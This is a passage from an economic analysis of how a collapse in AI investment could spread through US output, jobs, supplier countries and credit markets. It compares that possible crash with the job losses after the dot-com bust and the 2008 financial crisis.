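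Halving the four companies' capital spending would lower US output by about $230 billion, or 0.7 percent, if the multiplier on the domestic part of that spending is 1.5. That is enough to turn weak growth into a recession, but not to cause one when the economy is growing by 2 or 3 percent.

### Whose jobs are exposed

Construction workers and electricians are among the US groups exposed to a fall in AI investment. A little over 8 million people worked in construction in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 820,000 electricians in 2024. Most of them have never worked on a data centre. US employment figures group people by trade and industry, so they can't be used to count those working on AI projects.

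After a crash, builders who finished a data centre would have trouble finding work on other projects. Knightley found that data centres and electricity generation were the only kinds of construction where spending was growing. High mortgage rates were hurting house building, and chip-factory construction had fallen as federal subsidies ran out. Job losses would come gradually, as crews finished existing projects and no new ones began.

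The job losses would also be concentrated in a few places. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is about as big as 1,700 football fields, and the company has another large project in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of Meta's shared projects in the two states at $41 billion. A town near such a site would lose most of the construction jobs when the building was finished anyway, but a crash could stop the next project from replacing them.

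Factories that supply the building boom are also exposed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's March 2026 survey of regional business conditions found stronger manufacturing tied to data centres while consumers were becoming more cautious. Makers of transformers, cables and cooling equipment can sell to other customers, but few of those are growing as fast.

People who run finished data centres have safer jobs. A company that has paid for a data centre will usually keep it open as long as its revenue covers electricity and staff, even if it never earns back the cost of building it. The Census Bureau counted about half a million workers in the data centre industry in 2023, including people in web hosting and data processing.

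Technology workers' risk of losing their jobs depends heavily on their employer. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024, most of them at companies that don't depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Developers at start-ups could lose their jobs within months of a collapse. Hyperscalers can keep developers on while cutting construction, but some may lay off staff to protect profits.

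### Investment by companies with no link to AI

A loss of confidence could also spread to companies like the manufacturer that buys robots in Jeffrey Korzenik's example for Marketplace. That could make the losses much larger than those in the table, but nobody can estimate the effect well beforehand.

There may be less business investment outside technology to lose than in an ordinary boom. Knightley found that it was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026. Fortune reported that investment in equipment other than computers and communications fell by 17 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Companies that have already postponed purchases have fewer left to postpone, though they could still cancel the postponed ones.

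### The countries that make the equipment

In the worked example, more than half of the cancelled spending would have gone abroad. According to Knightley, US imports of technology equipment have tripled in two years to about $60 billion a month. The countries that supply this equipment have much smaller economies than the US.

Fiori and colleagues studied how US technology investment affected other countries between 1993 and 2019. Output in Taiwan and South Korea responded more than their total trade with the United States would suggest, because both specialise in chips and related equipment. Mexico responded about as strongly, probably because its factories assemble equipment and make parts for American companies. Canada trades heavily with the United States but was much less affected.

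The current AI boom has pushed growth in some economies well above forecasts. South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with the 1.8 percent the IMF had expected, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell slightly short. In October the IMF again raised its forecasts for several economies that supply the AI industry, Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*.

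These countries could therefore have a recession even if the United States avoided one. An economist interviewed in TaiwanPlus' *Could an AI Market Correction Threaten Taiwan's Growth?* warned that Taiwan's exports and growth could slow if major companies invested less. Downturns abroad would also hurt the United States by reducing its exports.

### What could grow if AI building stopped

Data centres compete with other projects for workers, materials, electricity and loans. Private investment as a share of US output has been roughly flat since 2018, according to the Minneapolis Fed, while the share going to housing has fallen. AI investment may therefore have replaced other investment as well as adding to it. If so, a halt to AI building would free resources for some of those other projects.

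Housing is the most obvious candidate. Home-building investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blamed competition from data centres, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blamed high mortgage rates. Mortgage rates seem the more likely main cause, because housing investment had also fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. Electricians no longer needed at data centres could wire houses instead, but builders will hire them only if people can afford to buy homes.

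Buyers of electronics could benefit sooner. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported that AI companies' demand has raised the price of memory chips and, in turn, consumer electronics. If data-centre orders collapsed, makers of phones and cars could buy memory more cheaply. Lower demand for electricity could also reduce power prices, although utilities that had built new plants for data centres might try to recover the cost from their remaining customers.

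Cheaper chips, power and building work would help bring inflation down. Brown reported that prices in October were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. Lower inflation would make it easier for the Fed to cut interest rates, and home builders and manufacturers would then gain from cheaper loans. But construction workers could lose their jobs months before any of these projects began, and a household that had just lost a third of its savings would be unlikely to buy a new house.

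## Whether debt would turn share losses into a credit crisis

Shareholders who lose money may spend less, but nobody else has to cover their loss. When a borrower cannot repay, the lender takes a loss and may have less to lend to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Almost every employer uses credit in some form, so debt could spread the damage from an AI crash to parts of the economy that have little to do with AI shares or data centres.

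### From a missed payment to a lost job

Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan. The lenders can take the chips if the company stops paying. It must repay $1.6 billion a year for five years, plus 9 percent interest. It rents out the chips for $3.5 billion a year and spends $0.7 billion on electricity, buildings and staff, which leaves $2.8 billion for the lenders and shareholders.

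In the second year, several AI developers cut back and the rent for chips falls by 40 percent. The neocloud has $1.4 billion left after running costs and owes its lenders about $2.2 billion, so it cannot make its payments. In better times it would borrow from someone else to cover the gap, but new lenders see the same low rents and refuse.

The lenders, who are owed $6.4 billion, take the chips and sell them. Because other failing operators are selling chips too, the lenders get only $4 billion and lose $2.4 billion. The low price also reduces the value of the chips that healthier operators have pledged as collateral for their own loans, which makes those loans harder to renew.

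One of the lenders is a private credit fund with $20 billion of loans, funded half by its investors and half by banks. The banks don't let the fund owe them more than its investors' stake is worth. The fund's share of the loss is $1 billion, which reduces that stake to $9 billion. The fund can then owe the banks only $9 billion, so the $1 billion loss cuts the loans it can hold by $2 billion, to $18 billion.

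Another of the fund's borrowers is a profitable company that makes kitchen cabinets and has never sold anything to the AI industry. In a normal year the fund would renew the company's loan. This time the owner has to find another lender or repay the money by cancelling a new production line and dismissing staff.

This chain of events can stop at any point. Rents may hold up, the neocloud may find a rich buyer, the lenders may have no debts of their own, or a bank may take over the cabinet maker's loan. The outcome depends largely on weak companies' share of the debt and on how many lenders would have to cut back lending at the same time.

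### Who has borrowed, and how

Hyperscalers borrow mainly by selling bonds. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), a chapter of its April report on financial stability, put the total debt of ten hyperscalers at about $800 billion. The ten include three Chinese companies as well as Apple and IBM, and some of the debt has nothing to do with AI. Hyperscalers issued less than 1 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds in 2024 and now issue 10 percent, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Fortune's figure for AI borrowers in June was nearly half, so the two must count different companies or different markets.

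Hyperscalers can also get a data centre without borrowing for it themselves. A separate company (a special-purpose vehicle) borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. The lenders have a claim on that company and its rent but usually not on the hyperscaler's other income. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by EnterpriseAM, technology groups had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre financing into such vehicles, with Oracle accounting for the largest part. Investment firms including Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and Blue Owl supplied tens of billions of dollars of that financing.

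A long lease resembles a debt for the tenant, who must pay the rent whether or not the space is useful. It also makes the landlord's loan look safe. But if the loan lasts longer than the lease, the landlord may have to find a new tenant in a depressed market, unless the original tenant has promised to cover some of the losses, as Meta has at Hyperion.

Neoclouds more often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023 and another $7.5 billion in 2024. Other owners of data centres sell investors securities backed by their future rents.

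| Form of debt | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hyperscalers' own debt | About $800 billion, some of it unrelated to AI | IMF |
| Special-purpose vehicles | More than $120 billion | EnterpriseAM |
| Leases that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have signed but not begun | $652 billion, payable over many years | Company filings |
| Securities that pay investors from data-centre rents or mortgages | $46 billion issued since 2018 | IMF |

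The rows overlap, because a special-purpose vehicle may repay its loan with a hyperscaler's lease payments. Adding the rows together would count some money twice.

Private credit is likely to supply much of the next round of data-centre funding. Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025, in figures included in the IMF's April chapter, that data centres would cost $2.9 trillion through 2028. Hyperscalers' own cash would cover $1.4 trillion and private credit $800 billion, with bonds, securities and private investors supplying the rest. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that about half of AI infrastructure spending would need outside finance, mostly debt. Hyperscalers have since raised their spending plans, and their free cash flow has shrunk, so the need for loans is probably larger now.

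Investors have also borrowed to buy shares. Stan reports that hedge funds' share positions and investors' margin loans (loans from brokers to buy shares) together equal about 15 percent of the yearly output of advanced economies. The borrowing itself is smaller, because the figure counts whole share positions. The figure also covers all shares, not only those of AI companies. Even so, falling prices may force the sale of borrowers' shares, because brokers demand more cash or sell the shares themselves.

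Some funds are designed so that they must sell when share prices fall. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of a share index and has $100 million of investors' money needs $200 million of exposure to shares. If the index falls 10 percent, the fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of exposure. It must then sell $20 million of shares to bring its exposure back to double. The IMF found that shares in which these funds have large positions swing more during the trading day, but mainly when the whole market is under stress. The funds reportedly contributed to a one-day fall of 12 percent in South Korea's main share index early in the 2026 Middle East war.

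### How one failure would spread through a circular deal

In October 2026 the IMF published a review of 14 circular deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reported in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post on the IMF's blog, that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The investors, led by hyperscalers, put money into financially weaker AI companies, which promised to buy cloud services or chips in return. According to Stan, a handful of those companies account for most of the financing and promised purchases.

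Even if these companies put all $950 billion of equity and debt from the deals toward the purchases they have promised, they would be $450 billion short, and somebody would still have to repay the loans. The rest of the money has to come from customers who pay for AI, or from new investors who expect those customers to arrive.

In a hypothetical deal with the same proportions at a hundredth of the size, a cloud company invests $3 billion in an AI developer, lenders provide $6.5 billion, and the developer promises to buy $14 billion of computing over seven years. The cloud company borrows to build a data centre for the developer. Two years later, the developer's customers move to a cheaper rival, it can't attract new investors, and it fails after buying $4 billion of computing.

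The cloud company loses its $3 billion stake and $10 billion of expected sales. It must also keep repaying the loan for a data centre that is now half empty. The developer's lenders get back only part of their $6.5 billion. The cloud company's share price then drops because investors had included the $10 billion in their forecasts, and the company cancels its next order for chips. If the chip maker has also invested in AI developers, it loses sales just as those investments are falling in value.

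In a circular deal, a supplier that has invested in its customer can lose both the customer and its stake at once, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, described the combined blow to equity, debt and revenue as a "triple whammy".

Lending to your own customers can be reasonable. Car makers have done it for a century, and a chip maker may understand an AI developer's prospects better than a bank does. But car makers spread their loans over millions of buyers, while chip makers lend to far fewer AI developers. Circular deals also make it hard to know how much computing customers would buy with their own money, a concern the European Central Bank (ECB) raised in its *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026). OpenAI is one of the companies central to these deals, so its revenue shortfall that autumn worried its suppliers' shareholders as well as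 its own.

Share prices in the circle have also become more closely linked. The IMF studied seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, from early September to the end of December 2025. Their shares gained about 12 percent on average after allowing for the wider market, and the IMF, using a model, attributed 7 percentage points of that to rises in some of the companies' shares lifting the others. The estimate depends heavily on the model, but the same links could also make the shares fall together.

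Not all of the $650 billion of debt would go bad if the weaker companies failed, because they owe only about $320 billion of it, according to Stan. The rest is presumably owed by their suppliers and by vehicles that build data centres for them. A hyperscaler that supplies them could keep paying its lenders out of other profits, and its shareholders would bear the loss, but a heavily indebted supplier might fail too.

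EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026) reported in November that IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva put the total in circular deals at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt. The total was slightly above the October figure.

### Why chips make poor collateral

A lender who accepts AI chips as collateral has to guess how quickly they will lose most of their value, whereas a house is usually worth about as much after five years. The table follows a loan of 80 against chips that cost 100. It assumes that the borrower repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments and that the chips lose the same amount of value every year.

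| Years after purchase | Still owed | Chips' value if they last seven years | Chips' value if they last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 64 | 86 | 67 |
| 2 | 48 | 71 | 33 |
| 3 | 32 | 57 | 0 |

If the chips last seven years, the lender could always get the money back by selling them. If they last three, the lender is 15 short after two years and 32 short after three. A crash could cause the same shortfall even if the chips still work, because their price depends on what AI companies will pay to use them. The collateral therefore loses value when the borrower is most likely to fail.

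Lenders know this, and many also require the borrower to have a contract with a customer who will rent the chips for most of the loan's life. A neocloud with Microsoft as its customer is a much safer borrower than one that rents to start-ups, because the customer's creditworthiness can matter more than the quality of the chips.

The same problem is milder for hyperscalers because they borrow against the whole company. In April, the IMF compared the value of ten hyperscalers' property and equipment with the amount they deduct from profit each year for wear and ageing. The comparison implied that these assets last about seven years on average, but the IMF warned that advanced chips could be obsolete within two.

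Their property and equipment was worth 46 percent of a year's revenue. Writing it off over seven years costs 6.6 cents a year for each dollar of revenue. Writing it off over three years costs 15.3 cents, which cuts annual profit by almost 9 cents. The IMF calculated a cut of slightly more than 9 cents.

The companies would also have to replace equipment sooner. The Fund estimated that if they borrowed all the extra money, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default would rise by about 0.6 percentage points from its starting range of 0.2 to 1.6 percent. Investors would consider the companies much riskier, but the companies could afford the higher borrowing costs. An extra 0.6 percent on $1 trillion of debt would be $6 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the four biggest US hyperscalers are investing in 2026.

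The IMF concluded that obsolescence was mainly a business risk and not an immediate threat to the financial system. Its three-year case is harsh because it assumes that buildings and power equipment, as well as chips, last only three years. But it uses figures from the end of 2025, and hyperscalers have bought a lot of equipment since. In a more extreme case, where their property and equipment was worth a full year's revenue and lasted three years, their combined operating profit would fall to zero. Hyperscalers are still far from that point, but rapid investment moves them towards it unless revenue grows as quickly.

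### Why banks could survive and still lend less

The best evidence that losses would not spread into a credit crisis comes from tests of bank losses. *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ECB, found that euro area financial institutions had limited direct exposure to private credit. In an ECB simulation of a severe shock to those markets, banks lost no more than 1.3 percent of their equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses (Insurance Journal, *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says*, 2026). Euro area banks also have much less invested in private credit than they once had in American subprime mortgages, according to Ara.

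Banks did well in the simulation partly because their loans to private credit funds are small and partly because the funds must repay banks before paying their own investors. In the worked example, the fund had $10 billion from investors and $10 billion from banks, so its loans would have to lose more than half their value before the banks lost anything.

But the rule that protects the banks also forces the fund to shrink. After losing $1 billion, the fund had to cut lending by $2 billion, although the banks were never in danger. The banks would pass a test that measures only their losses, even though the cabinet maker would lose its loan. The ECB results are therefore good evidence that an AI bust would not cause European banks to fail, but much weaker evidence that employers would keep their credit.

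In December 2025, the Bank of England began a more relevant exercise, which examines how banks and private-market funds would interact in a severe global downturn. Estimating how much they would cut lending is harder than estimating their losses, because each lender's decision depends on what the others do.

Banks are much more exposed to other financial firms than to AI companies. In October 2025 the IMF put US and European banks' exposure to hedge funds, private credit funds and other non-banks at $4.5 trillion, or about 9 percent of their loans on average. Most of this has no direct connection to AI. By April 2026 the IMF calculated that banks' exposure to non-banks worldwide had grown to almost 13 percent of world output. Nearly half of it crossed borders, and Canadian, Japanese and British banks supplied much of the foreign lending to American funds. Losses in the United States could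 therefore reduce lending in other countries.

Vamvakidis and Wu reported that in the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets fell below the capital that regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The test covers a broad economic shock, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI losses alone. But if an AI crash caused a recession, banks would also lose money on mortgages, credit cards and ordinary business loans, which would be a bigger problem for most of them than data centres.

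The ECB's view became more cautious during 2026. In its November review, it still judged that a correction in AI-related assets would not materially affect banks directly, but warned that they could lose money through their links with non-banks. The ECB was also considering inspecting banks' data-centre loans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026). Inspectors would check how banks estimate future income from the projects, value the collateral and set money aside for defaults. Supervisors examine a type of lending more closely when it is growing, so the plan does not mean that the loans are already failing.

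### Funds that cannot repay everyone at once

Panics have often closed banks because customers can withdraw their deposits in a day. Unlike the banks of 2008, most private credit funds don't face this danger. Their investors agree to leave their money in for years, so the funds can wait for troubled borrowers to recover.

About a fifth of direct lending, the part of private credit made up of loans straight to companies, comes from funds that allow regular withdrawals. Many of these funds cap withdrawals at 5 percent of the fund's value each quarter. Their loans are hard to sell quickly without a large discount, so an investor who expects trouble has good reason to ask for their money back before others do.

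The IMF estimated that some of these funds could keep paying out 5 percent a quarter for about 9 to 11 quarters under mild stress, and 5 to 7 under a moderate shock. The money would run out much sooner if managers paid out more than 5 percent, or if companies drew on the credit lines the funds had promised them.

Managers have already had to use the caps. The New Arab reported that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds as investors grew nervous. A cap prevents a fire sale, but borrowers can still lose funding. If a fund pays out 5 percent every quarter and attracts no new money, it shrinks by almost a fifth in a year, which it can do only by renewing fewer loans.

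Promised credit lines make a credit shortage worse because companies that expect one draw on their lines early to make sure of the money. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that funds could then struggle to find enough cash and would cut credit to the companies that need it most.

So far, much of the worry about private credit has come from AI's success. Roughly a fifth of direct lending goes to software companies, and investors fear that AI will let customers replace those companies' products. The cause of a collapse in AI valuations would therefore matter more to lenders than to shareholders. If valuations collapsed because the technology disappointed, software companies would become safer borrowers, which would offset some of the losses on data centres. If valuations collapsed because a price war made good AI very cheap, private credit funds could lose money on both.

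Insurers and pension funds own a growing share of these loans. They lost more than banks in the ECB's simulation, but their customers usually cannot all withdraw their savings at once, so the institutions have less need to sell quickly. However, Vamvakidis and Wu warn that many of them rely on the same few asset managers and could sell the same assets at the same time.

### Strong borrowers and weak ones

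In April the IMF found that hyperscalers and chip designers had strong finances, while companies that operate data centres or supply their power were more fragile. It projected $3.4 trillion of AI investment by 2029 and expected hyperscalers to make 70 percent of it. As long as hyperscalers also do most of the borrowing, most AI debt is owed by companies that could repay it even if their AI projects earned nothing for several years.

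Neoclouds are in a worse position, because they need to keep borrowing to buy new chips. When technology shares fell in early November 2026, bond investors demanded a higher return for lending to AI companies, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *欧洲央行据称拟审查银行数据中心贷款* (2026). If the neocloud in the example had to replace its remaining $6.4 billion loan at 12 percent instead of 9, it would pay about $190 million more in interest in the first year. It could afford that while rents stayed high, but not after they fell by 40 percent.

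Oracle is between the two groups. It has a large, profitable software business, but it has relied heavily on special-purpose vehicles, and its share price has fallen. Lower share prices and higher borrowing costs are signs that investors are worried, but they can come long before a default or without one. They can even prevent some losses by stopping weak companies from taking on more debt that they might later be unable to repay.

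For a rough estimate of the credit squeeze the known debts could cause, suppose lenders lost a third of the $650 billion in circular deals, or about $215 billion. If the whole loss fell on funds that had borrowed as much as the one in the example, they would have to cut their lending by about $430 billion. That is around 2 percent of the more than $20 trillion that American businesses outside finance owe. Many companies would have trouble renewing loans, but most would still find credit. The cut could well be smaller, because hyperscalers and lenders without debts would absorb part of the loss.

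The damage could also be much larger if lenders who had lost nothing became afraid to lend. That is more likely when nobody knows who holds the bad loans, and special-purpose vehicles and private funds disclose far less than banks or listed companies. In 2025 the failures of First Brands, which made car parts, and Tricolor, which sold and financed used cars, led regulators to ask whether private credit had wider problems, even though both were tiny compared with the companies at the centre of the AI boom.

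Large employers could get through a few months of panic by using their cash or selling bonds. Midsize companies that depend on one private credit fund would have fewer options, especially if their loans came due while lenders were cutting back. Job losses from a credit squeeze would therefore probably begin at businesses too small to sell bonds, in whatever industries the troubled funds had lent to.

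## What the dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis did to jobs

The S&P 500 lost 49 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and 57 percent between October 2007 and March 2009. Although the two falls were roughly similar in size, US employers cut 2 percent of all jobs in the downturn of 2001 to 2003 and more than 6 percent in the downturn of 2008 to 2010. The size of a crash is therefore a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs.

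### From share prices to jobs, 2000 to 2003

The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates when the dot-com boom ended, as it was again in late 2026. According to JM Financial Services' *IMF compares current surging AI investment to dot-com boom of late 1990s* (2025), the Fed raised its main rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation. The Nasdaq peaked at 5,049 in March 2000 and had fallen 78 percent, to 1,114, by October 2002.

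The early months of the dot-com crash looked a lot like the autumn of 2026. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, compares seven technology companies whose shares traded in both booms. By late November 2026, Intel's shares had fallen 64 percent from their high, compared with 60 percent by the end of 2000. Nvidia's had fallen 48 percent, compared with 62 percent in 2000, and Oracle's had fallen 60 percent, compared with 37 percent. In both years investors moved money into other industries, which limited the fall in the S&P 500 to 12 percent in 2026 and almost 15 percent in 2000. The comparison leaves out the many internet companies that disappeared after 2000, so it understates how far technology shares as a whole fell in the dot-com crash.

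Krugman (2026) points out in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that the dot-com crash came in stages, with a lull after the first steep fall. Most of the damage to the S&P 500 came later. A partial rebound like that of late November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the worst is over.

Companies cut investment as share prices fell. Telecoms firms had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they had customers for, and internet start-ups that could no longer sell shares stopped buying servers and software. Inflation-adjusted business investment fell about 2 percent in 2001 and 7 percent in 2002.

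Household spending kept growing by about 2.5 percent a year, even though shareholders had lost trillions of dollars. It might have grown faster without the crash, but the Fed cut its rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001, Congress cut taxes, and house prices kept rising, which together were enough to hide any effect of the lost wealth. Baker's argument that an AI crash would cause a recession depends on nothing replacing the lost spending, and in 2001 housing replaced much of it.

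The recession lasted only from March to November 2001. Employers cut 1.2 percent of jobs in those eight months, according to Goodman and Mance's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment loss and the 2007–09 recession* (2011).

Employers went on cutting jobs for almost two years after output recovered from the 2001 recession. Employment reached its low in August 2003, when there were 2.7 million fewer jobs than in February 2001. No other decline since records began in 1939 has lasted as long. The Economic Policy Institute counted about 1.1 million jobs lost after the recession officially ended. At the same stage of the recovery from the 1990–91 recession, employers had added 876,000.

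In *The “Jobless Recovery” From the 2001 Recession*, a 2003 report for Congress, Labonte and Levine noted that most measures of the economy other than employment had shown sustained improvement by then. Output could grow without more jobs because output per worker was rising quickly. This may be partly because employers had automated routine work during the slump.

Unemployment rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to a peak of 6.3 percent in June 2003, according to Baker's *Jobless Rate Soars to 6.1 Percent, 84,000 Jobs Lost*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2003) reported that 1.9 million people, more than a fifth of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in August 2003.

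The same release gives an idea of how many of the lost jobs were in technology. Since March 2001, the information sector, which includes telecoms and software publishing, had lost 459,000 jobs, or about 12 percent. Firms that design computer systems had lost another 232,000. Together, these losses equal about a quarter of the 2.7 million jobs lost.

Manufacturers had cut far more jobs, about 2.7 million since July 2000, or nearly 16 percent of their total. Some made chips and telecoms equipment, but many others were losing customers to foreign competitors, and factory employment had begun to fall before the crash.

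Several other shocks hit the economy in those years. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 sharply reduced air travel and hotel stays. Accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom damaged confidence in company profits, and WorldCom's failure in July 2002 was the largest US bankruptcy until then. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to American customers. The crash and these other shocks together led to the loss of 2.7 million jobs, and nobody can say exactly how many of those losses the crash caused.

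If unemployment rose by the same 2.3 points from its November 2026 level, it would again reach 6.3 percent, and about four million more people would be out of work. That would be a serious downturn, but well short of mass unemployment.

### From house prices to jobs, 2006 to 2010

Cheap mortgages helped the economy recover from the dot-com bust and then contributed to a much worse crisis. Goodman and Mance report that the value of households' property rose by more than a third between 2003 and 2006. Homeowners borrowed against these gains to buy cars and other goods, taking out more than $1.4 trillion in 2005 alone. By one estimate, this borrowing accounted for at least a quarter of the growth in consumer spending. Lenders also made more subprime loans, which go to people who would not qualify for an ordinary mortgage.

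Housing weakened long before share prices did. Sales of new homes peaked in July 2005, and by January 2006 builders were starting fewer houses. Construction employment peaked in April 2006, and finance employment peaked that December. Foreclosures reached a record in 2007. The S&P 500 kept rising until October of that year, two months before the recession began.

The 2007–09 recession looked like an ordinary one for its first nine months. Oil prices had doubled in the year to June 2008 and consumers were buying fewer cars and appliances, but employment had fallen by only 1.2 percent, about the same as in the entire 2001 recession.

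In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Credit markets seized up and banks tightened lending standards. From October 2008 to March 2009, the country lost a net average of 712,000 jobs a month. The six-month total of 4.3 million was far more than the number lost in the entire downturn after the dot-com crash.

Employment fell by 8.75 million, or 6.3 percent, from its peak in January 2008 to February 2010. The unemployment rate rose from 5.0 percent in December 2007 to 9.5 percent in June 2009, when the recession officially ended. It peaked at 10.0 percent that October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012).

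These figures understate how much work disappeared, because employers also cut the remaining staff's hours. Total hours worked fell by 9.8 percent between June 2007 and October 2009. Job openings fell by 44 percent during the recession, so people who lost their jobs had fewer to apply for.

The table compares the two recessions by industry, using Goodman and Mance's figures.

| Change in employment | March–November 2001 | December 2007–June 2009 |
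|---|---|---|
| All industries | −1.2% | −5.4% |
| Manufacturing | −6.6% | −14.6% |
| Information | −4.9% | −7.6% |
| Construction | −1.1% | −19.8% |
| Retail | −1.3% | −6.7% |
| Leisure and hospitality | −0.1% | −3.4% |
| Finance | +0.6% | −5.8% |
| Education and health | +2.6% | +3.3% |

The 2007–09 recession lasted more than twice as long as the 2001 recession, which explains some of the difference in job losses. Manufacturing and information lost jobs slightly faster per month in 2001. But the 2001 recession hardly affected restaurants, hotels, builders or lenders, while the later one hit nearly every industry except health care and education. Private services accounted for nearly half of the jobs lost in the later recession, compared with the usual share of about a quarter.

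Household spending also behaved very differently. Average spending per household fell almost 8 percent after inflation, from $52,203 in 2007 to $48,109 in 2010. Economists have tried to work out how much of the damage came from households that had lost wealth and how much from businesses that could not borrow. In *How does household credit affect employment?*, Mondragon (2015) adds a third possibility, that households cut back because they could no longer get credit.

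### Jobs in the places where housing wealth fell most

House prices collapsed in parts of California, Nevada and Florida but barely fell in much of Texas. In *What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?*, Mian and Sufi (2014) used these differences to study how lost wealth affected jobs.

Mian and Sufi's study, like the county study of share prices, separated shops and restaurants from factories that sell to the whole country. They found that counties with larger losses of housing wealth lost more jobs in businesses that depend on local customers. They checked whether a collapse in construction, problems in particular industries, uncertainty about government policy or tighter credit could explain this pattern, and concluded that none did. They also found no significant growth in industries that sell to other places, so factories in the worst-hit counties did not hire the waiters and shop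 assistants who had lost their jobs.

In a 2012 draft, they estimated that households' losses explained almost 4 million of the jobs lost between 2007 and 2009, or 65 percent of the job losses in their data. That figure is less certain than the comparison between counties because they had to assume that demand for goods sold nationwide fell in proportion to demand for local services.

Households cut their spending more when they lose housing wealth than when they lose the same amount on shares. Mian and Sufi (2010), in *Housing Labor Mobility and Unemployment*, estimated that households spent 5 to 7 cents less for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, compared with 1 to 3 cents in the most careful estimates for shares. Households in poorer, more indebted areas cut back most.

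Debt helps explain the difference. Suppose a family owns a $200,000 house with a $170,000 mortgage and has no other savings. If the house loses 20 percent of its value, the family owes $10,000 more than the house is worth. It can't refinance or borrow for a new car, and it may not be able to sell and move to a place with more jobs. A couple with $1 million in shares and no debt who lose $400,000 have lost ten times as much, but they still have $600,000 and can keep spending much as before.

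### Jobs at firms whose banks were in trouble

In *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich examined what happened to businesses that lost access to credit. He matched the borrowing records of about 2,000 companies outside finance with confidential government data on their employment.

Chodorow-Reich compared firms according to the health of the banks they had borrowed from before the crisis. Comparing firms that got loans with firms that didn't would prove little, because banks refuse loans to firms that are already in trouble. A firm is about seven times as likely to borrow from its previous lender as it would be if past relationships didn't matter, so it suffers when that lender is short of money. The banks' problems also came mainly from mortgages and from each other, not from loans to these firms.

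He measured the health of each firm's lenders in four ways:

- how much they lent to other borrowers during the crisis
- how closely they had worked with Lehman on loans
- how sensitive their share prices were to the value of mortgage securities
- selected items in their accounts.

In the year after Lehman failed, firms with weaker lenders were less likely to get a loan, paid more interest if they did, and cut more jobs. *The collapse in bank lending in 2008-09 led directly to falling employment* (Chodorow-Reich, 2014) reports that employment grew by 4.75 percentage points more, on average, at firms whose lenders were two standard deviations healthier. Two standard deviations is roughly the gap between a lender well below average and one well above it. For a firm with 200 workers, the difference in employment growth comes to nine or ten jobs.

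The effect was strong at small and medium-sized firms, but he could not detect one at the largest. He calculated that tighter credit explained a third to a half of job losses at the small and medium-sized firms he studied. For this estimate, he assumed that every firm would otherwise have had the healthiest lender available, and that one firm's troubles did not affect employment at other firms.

Firms that borrowed from weak banks seem to have cut more jobs in 2008 because their lenders cut credit, rather than because the firms were weaker to begin with. They were in similar industries and places to firms with healthy lenders, and had done no worse than other firms in the 2001 recession. The timing also fits this explanation. Smaller firms cut jobs much faster than the largest ones in the two quarters after Lehman failed, and the gap closed in the summer of 2009 as markets for lending between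 banks stabilised.

Greenstone, Mas and Nguyen (2014) reached a less alarming conclusion. They used banks' market shares in each county before the crisis to predict how much lending the county would lose. Banks made fewer loans to small businesses in counties with larger predicted losses, but the effect on employment was small, though statistically significant.

The two studies may differ partly because when one firm cuts jobs, its rivals may add some. If a bakery that can't renew its loan dismisses five people and a better-financed bakery in the same county hires three of them, comparing the two firms will exaggerate the job losses, because the county has lost only two jobs. But comparing counties misses the damage that a banking panic does everywhere at once. Neither study can show how many jobs the credit crisis eliminated nationwide, though Chodorow-Reich's is good evidence that individual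 employers cut jobs because their lenders were in trouble.

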